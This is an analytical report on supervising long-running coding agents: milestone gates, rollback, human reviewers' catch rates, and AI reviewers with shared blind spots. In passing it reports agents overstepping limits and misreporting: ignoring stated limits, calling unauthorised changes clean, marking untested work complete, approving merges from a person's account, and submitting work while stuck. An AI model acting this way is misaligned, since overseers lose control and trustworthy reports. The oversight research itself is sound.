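Abdo and Brom provide a rare audit of a gated workflow in use. In September and October 2026, they used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for nine features in seven projects, including software, books and their own paper. They approved each planning document before the next stage began. A reviewer agent that could read files but not change them checked each document against a fixed list of defects. A coordinating agent then gave each subtask to a new agent and listed the files it could change.

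In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewer agent reported a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of the 20 documents it reviewed for the first time. In six cases, a report listed no blocking problems, but a later review found one in the revised document.

After each block of subtasks, the coordinating agent compared the project's files with a list made at the start. If a file had changed without permission, the agent was supposed to record the change and stop. It flagged changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four. It also recorded some other undeclared changes as clean or added them to its new starting list.

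Most of the flagged changes came from the researchers' requests during the work or from the computer's normal operation, and the agents doing the subtasks left only one undeclared change in the project folder. The agents therefore caused little harm here, but the same coordinator might also continue after a serious change. The researchers audited a workflow they had designed, without a comparison group, so the results don't establish how much the gates improved the work.

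Almost all of these controls were instructions to a model. Abdo and Brom cite a study of scientific software in which one loop ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30 that was stated only in its instructions. A program can count rounds and stop the loop at the limit. It can also compare file lists and block the next stage if they differ, whether or not the change seems important.

Instructions are still worth giving. In a pilot test by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom also cite, an agent never acted outside its task when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised the rate of acting outside the task to 17.1%. The billing company should therefore tell the payments agent which files it may change and prevent it from changing any others.

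### What rollback can't restore

A rollback restores only what the harness saved. If the payments code emails 4,000 customers a wrong invoice, restoring the files won't remove the emails from their inboxes. The company can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. If the agent deletes records from another company's system, they are lost unless someone kept a copy.

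Resuming a run can cause harm by repeating actions the agent has already taken. If a run crashes after sending 600 of 1,000 emails, and the last saved state is from before the first email, the resumed agent would send those 600 again. Spec Kit resumes a failed run at the step where it stopped, so a half-finished step could cause the same problem. OpenAI's instructions require execution plans to explain how to repeat risky steps without harm. For the emails, the harness could record each one in a log that a rollback doesn't erase, and skip any address already in it.

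A person has to approve irreversible actions before they happen, and the approval should cover the exact action. GitHub advises placing a gate before destructive commands, but the gate shows only its own message and, if the team chooses, a file, not the command that will run next. A reviewer might approve "send the invoices" without noticing that the amounts are in cents instead of dollars. To prevent this, the agent could list every customer and amount in a file. The reviewer would check the total and a few entries, and the harness would then send exactly those invoices.

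Restricting access reduces the number of approvals needed. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the company's coding agent starts with network access turned off and can typically change files only in its current workspace. A separate setting determines when it must ask before acting. If the billing agent works this way through stage 6, it can't email a customer or charge a card, so nobody has to approve each command to prevent that. In stage 7 it needs to connect only to the payment company's test system.

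### Records that stop matching the work

Plans become outdated when the work changes and nobody updates them. If the plan still contains the refund rule that finance replaced after stage 6, the agent may build refunds that follow the old rule and still pass its own check. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs in which agents had an outdated instruction file that conflicted with the existing code. When nobody corrected them, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

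Lopopolo's team found that one large instruction file quickly went out of date, and replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to separate documents. An agent now regularly checks for obsolete documents. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 code repositories. The practitioners found that agents behaved more reliably with specifications, but that planning and review took more effort. They compared specifications with code mainly when they completed a change, so later differences could go unnoticed. Many specifications also included technical details, which may help an agent but become outdated as the code changes. The billing company could reduce the risk of unnoticed differences by having the harness block a stage if the specification has changed since the plan was last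 approved.

Agents also mark subtasks complete too early. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* summarises Anthropic's finding that agents often did this without testing a feature from end to end. In a later music application, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, which the evaluator found only in its second round. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2026 talk, Anthropic kept its feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. An agent can still change "failing" to "passing", so it would be safer to have a test program update the list and deny the agent permission to edit it.

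A summary can mislead by leaving out a failed test or an abandoned subtask. The harness can write part of the report from its own log, including every test that failed at the last save and every file that changed. The agent would then explain the failures instead of choosing which ones to mention.

The record of approvals can also be wrong. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup where someone other than the author had to approve each change. In 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Spec Kit also lets a team supply a gate's answer in advance. This is useful for automatic runs, but an "approve" in the log may then not reflect a review. The company should give reviewers accounts that the agent can't use and record who made each decision. Even then, a reviewer may approve a report after barely reading it.

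## How people behave at agent checkpoints, and what the checks achieve

A logged approval protects the task's owner only if the approver would have noticed a problem. Researchers have tested whether people notice problems in agents' work, though mostly on tasks that take minutes, such as filling a shopping cart or setting an alarm. Anthropic has also published figures on how its customers approve and interrupt agents in daily use.

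### Checking during the task or only at the end

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the start until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

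The researchers built a model of this pattern to decide where checks should go. In a simplified version, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$. A check takes $c$ seconds, inspecting one step takes $d$, explaining a correction takes $f$, and redoing one step takes $r$. If the user last verified step $i$ and will next check after step $j$, the expected time still to come, apart from the agent's first attempt at each step, is

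$$T(i,j) = c + p^{\,j-i}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\left[(m-i)d + f + (j-m+1)r + V(m-1)\right]$$

where $V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all later steps $j$, and $V$ is zero after the last step. The second term covers the case in which every step since the last check is right. The sum covers the cases in which the first mistake is at step $m$.

In the researchers' simulations of picture editing, a check took ten seconds, inspecting a step took three and redoing one took ten. Suppose a 12-step task has checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 instead of only at the end. If the agent goes wrong at step 3, the two extra checks take 20 seconds and save 80 seconds of repeated work. If it goes wrong at step 11, they still take 20 seconds but save 24 seconds of inspection.

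Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited pictures and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

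Most of this saving was the agent's time. Participants spent 17% less time finding errors, but finding errors took only about 22 seconds on average, so they saved roughly four seconds there. They also spent more time on checks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early checks get a task finished sooner, but weak evidence that they reduce the time experts spend on it.

It is also weak evidence about errors that get past the checks. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully. In the model, anyone who checks a wrong result recognizes it, but participants in the first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

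According to the model, agents need fewer checks as they improve. In a 16-step task, an agent that gets at most 70% of steps right should be checked after nearly every step, but one that gets 99% right needs only one check, at the end.

### When people check the plan

Catching an early mistake in a plan takes little effort, provided the reviewer can recognize one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent proposed it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the right result.

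| Task and quality of the agent's plan | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
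| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task required two trades. The agent's plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Even so, between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it to produce the right result. Most of those who could edit it didn't fix it.

People's edits also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% when people left everything to the agent and 75% when they could edit only the plan. Correcting the agent's actions helped in the Japan trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Across all six tasks, the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. People who were more involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

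He et al. conclude that plausible plans mislead people into trusting them. The currency task supports this well, but their overall measure of misplaced trust is too strict. It counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even though the imperfect plan for the credit card task led to the right result 78% of the time without help.

The participants also had no special knowledge of the tasks and had to learn unfamiliar rules for editing plans. The finance reviewer in the billing example, who knew the downgrade rule, would probably do better. A sensible precaution is to have the agent check any plan a reviewer has edited and report new contradictions before it starts work.

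### What a well-informed reviewer can add

In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a person and an agent write a plan together. The person can take over the agent's web browser and must approve actions that are hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a test that used a language model in place of the person. The test consisted of 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and reading files.

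The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a person's notes on how to solve each question. In the last case, it asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

Part of that last gain came from the simulated user supplying answers rather than supervising. It answered the 18% of questions on which the agent gave no answer, and it also sometimes gave the answer away. Still, the results suggest that a few well-timed hints from someone with private knowledge can help a lot. They don't show that a person would notice a mistake, since a simulated user doesn't get bored or have other work to do.

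### Whether people notice errors

Real people had more trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing prices for an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 price comparisons.

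One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, though the browser showed only two. Another, quoted in *Magentic-UI*, noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Better reports might have helped the first participant, but the second already had the relevant evidence.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the group was very small. If they hold up, a better display can save experts time without letting more errors through, but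 a reviewer who is wrongly confident may also be less willing to reopen the work later.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, failed a check, or passed every check despite a defect. People readily recognized the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt very confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't expose the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

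The stage 6 review of the billing service has the same weakness, because all 140 tests passed even though the time-zone mismatch remained. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. The exit criteria could therefore require the reviewer to write at least one new test for each stage.

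### How users supervise agents in practice

Researchers tell participants in experiments to supervise agents, whereas users of commercial agents can choose how closely to look. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what users of its coding agent, Claude Code, did in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act without any approvals | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
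| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the pattern as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching for trouble. That's plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

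Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, more often than people interrupted it and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are useful because they bring in a person without anyone monitoring the work. But an agent asks only when it recognizes it is unsure, and the billing agent had no reason to think its invoicing code used the wrong time zone.

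Reviews of finished code changes leave a public record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories. By its counts, a person took part in a recorded review of only about 16% of them, and other agents were the only reviewers of a further 23%. People may have read others without leaving a comment, so 16% is a minimum.

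### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after seeing many prompts.

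Other evidence supports that explanation. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people read permission prompts carefully, and 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a short command that runs a script can look routine whatever the script contains.

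However, a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything from a good agent. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times employees intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less may have been the right response to better work.

The approval rate alone can't separate these explanations. Each of the hypothetical reviewers below sees 1,000 requests and approves 970.

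| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Attentive half the time | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Clicking almost at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |

To tell them apart, the company needs to know what share of bad requests each reviewer rejects. It could have an expert examine a sample of approved requests in detail, but would need a very large sample if bad requests are rare. Planting errors is more efficient because the company already knows which requests contain them.

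### What happened when testers faced planted errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt was harmless because only the text had changed.

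Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the test to explain why the automatic reviewer would become the default. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the automatic reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. But the testers' catch rate is still low enough to be worrying, because developers protecting their own code would miss more than half of dangerous commands even if they caught three times as many as the testers did.

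Milestone reviewers might do better. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Ten reviews spread over a 200-hour task resemble plan approvals more than a stream of prompts. However, the 39% doesn't measure the share of flawed plans that users catch, because people often change a plan to suit their preferences, as many Magentic-UI users did. The currency experiment also showed that a real flaw can easily go unnoticed.

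The billing company could test its own reviewers by planting an error in a copy of a deliverable, waiting for the reviewer's decision, and then revealing and removing the error. Reviewers should know that this happens occasionally, but not when. The errors should resemble those that agents make, including integration errors, because a reviewer who spots an obvious typing mistake might still miss that two stages use different time zones.

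The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate how many real errors they missed. If reviewers catch a share $q$ of the planted errors and find $r$ real ones, then about $r/q$ real errors were present and they missed about $r(1-q)/q$. Reviewers who caught 6 of 10 planted errors and found 12 real ones would have missed about 8 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones.

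Ten planted errors are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. Catching 6 of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. The company would have to combine results from several tasks, which is easier if it runs agents regularly.

A low catch rate also makes it harder to choose a review interval. In the earlier cost model, a rate of 13.6% would shorten the best interval from 20 hours to about five. But if reviewers pay less attention as reviews become more frequent, the extra reviews would catch fewer errors than the model predicts.

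### How short the tested tasks are

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks far shorter than those that milestone reviews are for.

| Work | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues | About 4 minutes |
| Tasks in the experiment by He and colleagues | 5 to 7 minutes, including questionnaires |
| Magentic-UI's automated web tests | About 2 minutes for successes and 4 for failures |
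| Claude Code turns, early 2026 | 45 seconds, with one in a thousand over 45 minutes |
| One stage of the billing service | 20 hours |
| The whole billing service | 200 hours |

None of these experiments tested people on a task that took an agent more than an hour. One stage of the billing service is about 300 times as long as a task in the checking experiment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) examines long agent runs, but it tests whether automated monitors, rather than people, can find important choices that the agent didn't report to the user.

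Longer tasks also change what a check involves. Participants in the shopping task could check a cart against a list in seconds, while the billing reviewer has to judge 3,000 lines of code. The reviewer has more time to think and fewer interruptions, but many more places where they could miss an error.

A direct experiment would be expensive but possible. Researchers could record one 200-hour agent run and plant ten errors in it. Twenty experts would each spend 20 hours reviewing the deliverables stage by stage, and another twenty would each spend the same time reviewing the finished service. At the billing example's prices, the 800 expert-hours would cost $80,000 and the agent's work only $2,000. The experiment would show which group missed more errors, but it couldn't measure how much rework early corrections save, because the run is a recording.

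## Choosing which milestones a human reviews

Reviewing all ten stages of the billing service takes about 20 expert-hours. The company could save half of that by having people review only five stages, but it would need a rule for choosing them. The table compares four rules, which a company can also combine.

| Rule | What goes in | What triggers a human review | Which errors escape |
|---|---|---|---|
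| Random sampling | A list of finished stages | A random draw | Any error in a stage that isn't drawn |
| Review by consequence | An estimate of the harm an error could do | An estimate above a set limit | Errors in stages that looked harmless |
| Review on doubt | The agent's questions or stated confidence | A question, or confidence below a limit | Errors the agent is confident about |
| AI review first | The deliverable and its specification | A problem that an AI reviewer reports | Errors the AI reviewer misses |

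Under every rule, some errors also escape because the human reviewer overlooks them.

### Random sampling

Suppose a task has 20 stages, 10% of them (two) are faulty, and experts review five at random. The first faulty stage has a 15 in 20 chance of being among the 15 that nobody reviews, and the second then has a 14 in 19 chance. The probability that the sample includes at least one faulty stage is therefore

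$$1 - \frac{15 \times 14}{20 \times 19} \approx 45\%$$

The sample includes both faulty stages only 5% of the time. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the stages they review, about the median that Boehm and Basili reported, the chance of finding at least one falls to 28%. To have a 95% chance of including a faulty stage, the company would have to review 16 of the 20 stages, which saves little work.

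Sampling is much better at measuring quality across many tasks. In 40 such tasks, experts would review 200 of 800 stages. If they recognized every fault, they would find about 20 faulty stages and estimate the fault rate at 10%, give or take four percentage points. A sample of five stages from one task could only give an estimate of 0%, 20% or 40%.

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of reviews, not the amount of work. If the company ran 400 tasks instead of 40, the same 200 reviews would give nearly the same precision, so measuring quality needn't take more expert time as the work grows. But about 780 faulty stages would go unreviewed, up from about 60, so the reviews would give the customers of any one task little protection.

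*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to audits of whether people still understand the research that AI produces for them. If a quarter of audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 10% would fail, the same chance takes 44 audits. The paper proposes letting auditors choose many of their targets by importance or novelty, but drawing some at random to track trends.

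Some stages can have a higher chance of being drawn than others. If the company reviews every migration stage but only a quarter of pricing stages, it can count each faulty pricing stage it finds as four. In general, if stage $i$ has a known probability $\pi_i$ of being reviewed, the estimated number of faulty stages is the sum of $1/\pi_i$ over the faulty ones found. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement that starts from a model's predictions of the human verdicts and corrects them with the actual reviews. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the evaluator fixes the review probabilities in advance.

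If milestones are picked at random for human review, a program should pick them, not the agent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested agents that had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. As its title indicates, agents that see the same inputs don't choose independently.

### Review by consequence

Reviewing the riskiest work first should catch more harm per hour of expert time than reviewing a random sample. Meta has tested this on code changes with its Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a severe incident for users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses past changes to calculate how many incidents Meta would have prevented by holding back the riskiest changes. It compares a simple regression, based on facts such as the number of files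 changed and the programmer's experience, with a language model trained on past incidents.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught at random | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

When people can review only a few changes, choosing them by risk score selects several times as many incident-causing changes as choosing at random, but most incidents still come from changes outside the riskiest 10%. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes at the streaming service Prime Video lead to an incident. If Meta's language model worked equally well there and people reviewed the riskiest 100 of every 1,000 changes, their review would include only 21 of the 50 changes that would cause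 incidents. Holding back a change for review also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find what is wrong with it.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) tested extra review on 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. The researchers randomly gave about half of the changes an additional expert reviewer and a warning that the code's author could bypass. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on these changes, authors abandoned 13% more of them, and 9.6% more ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to completion rose by only 0.45%. The experiment is good evidence that a risk score can direct attention with little delay. It is weaker evidence that extra review reduces incidents, because the researchers didn't measure incidents and authors could avoid the extra step by getting their score below the threshold.

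A score also covers only the kind of work it was built for. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) notes that configuration changes cause another large group of incidents, so the company has begun building separate models for those changes. In the billing service, someone could review all the pricing code and still miss a wrong rate in the price table.

The billing company doesn't have thousands of past changes to learn from, but it can still rank stages by how much harm an error would do and how hard that harm would be to undo. This puts requirements, the data model, migration and deployment at the top. Metering would probably rank lower, although its timestamps put charges on the wrong invoice.

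### Review when the agent reports doubt

An agent that asked for help whenever it needed it would save experts the most time, since they wouldn't have to review work that was already right. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how close agents come to this. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, such as the value a program should use when it can't read its input. Agents could get each piece by asking a simulated colleague about it. The table shows the results for the software tasks, where a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

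| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The pass rates fell so far partly because one missed gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it notices all four in 1.5% of attempts. The agents did better on database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and passed 39% of the tasks.

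Many gaps became visible only during the work. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description, so a round of questions before stage 1 is not enough. Opus also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A harness could search the agent's log for such remarks and send those stages to a person.

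Newer models ask users more questions, but often about things the user has already said. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs on information-seeking tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 53% concerned something the user had already stated and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Users' answers can also do harm. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024. Every run with that question failed, while the run with the original request, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded.

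*CONTRA* (2026) filters out pointless questions by having the agent write a program for each possible answer. A question is worth asking if the programs behave differently. For the downgrade rule, the billing agent could produce one invoice that charges the old plan until the month ends and another that splits the month between the two plans. The invoices would differ, so the agent should ask. This method outperformed three others on a benchmark of coding questions, but the agent still has to think of the question first.

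Questions also take up attention when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can sometimes find the answer itself in the project's tests or history, which leaves the person free for another agent. But asking early lets the person reply while the agent works on something else.

The company could instead set a threshold for the agent's confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts when to audit so that the share of errors nobody audits stays below a chosen level. The method is designed for large volumes of decisions over time, and ten billing stages would be far too few to learn how often this agent is right when its confidence is 80%.

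### AI review first

An AI reviewer can read every line of every stage, so a person needs to look only at what it flags. Its usefulness depends on how many real faults it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each known to have introduced a defect into an open-source project. The best two, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of all the defects, and 46% and 49% of the high-severity ones. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate its ability to find defects.

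These rates don't show that AI reviewers are worse than people. The projects had merged all of these changes, so any human reviewers had missed the defects too. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead tested eight models on problems that human reviewers had flagged, and none found more than 31% of them.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review tool with two coding agents and shows the tradeoff between finding more and raising fewer false alarms.

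| AI reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, several models | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |

With 7–8% of comments matching a known problem, a person reads about 13 comments for each match. Some of the other 12 may correctly identify problems that the benchmark doesn't list, so the true share of false alarms may be lower. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

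An AI reviewer that misses most faults can still save time. Suppose 30 of 300 stages are faulty, and the reviewer flags a third of the faulty stages and a tenth of the sound ones. People then review 37 stages and see 10 of the faulty ones, compared with about four if they had picked 37 at random. The other 20 faulty stages pass without human review.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combines an AI reviewer with its risk score to decide which code changes need no human review. To skip human review, most AI-written changes must come from an approved source and have a low enough risk score. The AI reviewer must also place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The merged changes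 caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and teams later reversed them a third as often.

Most of that difference probably comes from selection, because the system accepts only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. The incidents that did occur are more informative, because experts examined them and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any. This is good evidence that people can skip reviewing routine changes, but few of the billing service's milestones are as routine as deleting unused code.

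### When the reviewer shares the worker's blind spots

If the AI reviewer is the same model as the agent, or was trained on much the same data, it will tend to miss the errors the agent makes. Suppose an agent does 1,000 pieces of work and gets 100 wrong. An AI reviewer judges each piece and misjudges 100 of them, so its accuracy is 90%. In the table, the first number in each cell assumes that the reviewer tends to misjudge the pieces the agent got wrong, and the number in brackets assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's.

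| | Reviewer judges correctly | Reviewer judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work is right | 860 (810) | 40 (90) |
| Agent's work is wrong | 40 (90) | 60 (10) |

A reviewer with independent errors lets 10 of the 100 faulty pieces through. A reviewer with shared blind spots lets 60 through, though its accuracy is still 90%. It also raises 40 false alarms instead of 90, so the people who handle its reports might prefer it.

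If the agent is wrong with probability $a$, the reviewer with probability $b$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of all work that is faulty and gets through is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.56. Even a correlation of 0.1 would nearly double the number of escaped errors, from 10 to 19.

Real models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. A reviewer model that checks an answer by comparing it with its own would approve every mistake the two models share.

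Models are also more likely to accept their own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models judge answers to questions about medical images. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. These models were far weaker than today's coding agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

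Having a different model review the work therefore seems sensible, but the reviewer's ability also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct the solutions without running them.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
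| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Opus, the stronger model on these problems, improved GPT-5.5's work, but GPT-5.5 made Opus's work worse, so using a different model did not always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

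Running the same reviewer again helps less each time, because the errors that remain are the ones it is most likely to miss. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated this for a hypothetical case in which half of the answers start out wrong and each check catches 70% of errors on average. Of the answers that pass five checks, 0.24% would be wrong if the checks were independent, compared with 4.7% if the correlation between checks were 0.3.

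The errors that AI reviewers share may also be the ones that matter most to the owner. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five common bugs in Claude-written code every time. For five bugs that required knowledge of a particular business, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. Any AI reviewer would have missed the billing agent's mistake about the unwritten downgrade rule.

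The company can choose an AI reviewer by how much it improves this agent's work instead of by its general accuracy. Bui and Mai did this in *Who Should Verify?* (2026) for four models that reviewed one another's answers to exam questions. The procedure they chose from audited results was 2.94 percentage points more accurate than the reviewer that was most accurate on its own, though the same method made no difference for a set of numerical reports. The company should repeat the test when it changes agents. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that reviewers detect these more easily.

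### Combining the rules

For the billing service, people could always review the requirements, the data model, migration and deployment. An AI reviewer would check the other six stages, and a person would look at whatever it flagged and answer the agent's questions. The harness would also pick two of those six stages at random for a full human review, flagged or not. At two hours each, the six planned human reviews would take 12 expert-hours, instead of 20 for all ten stages, plus the time spent on flags and questions.

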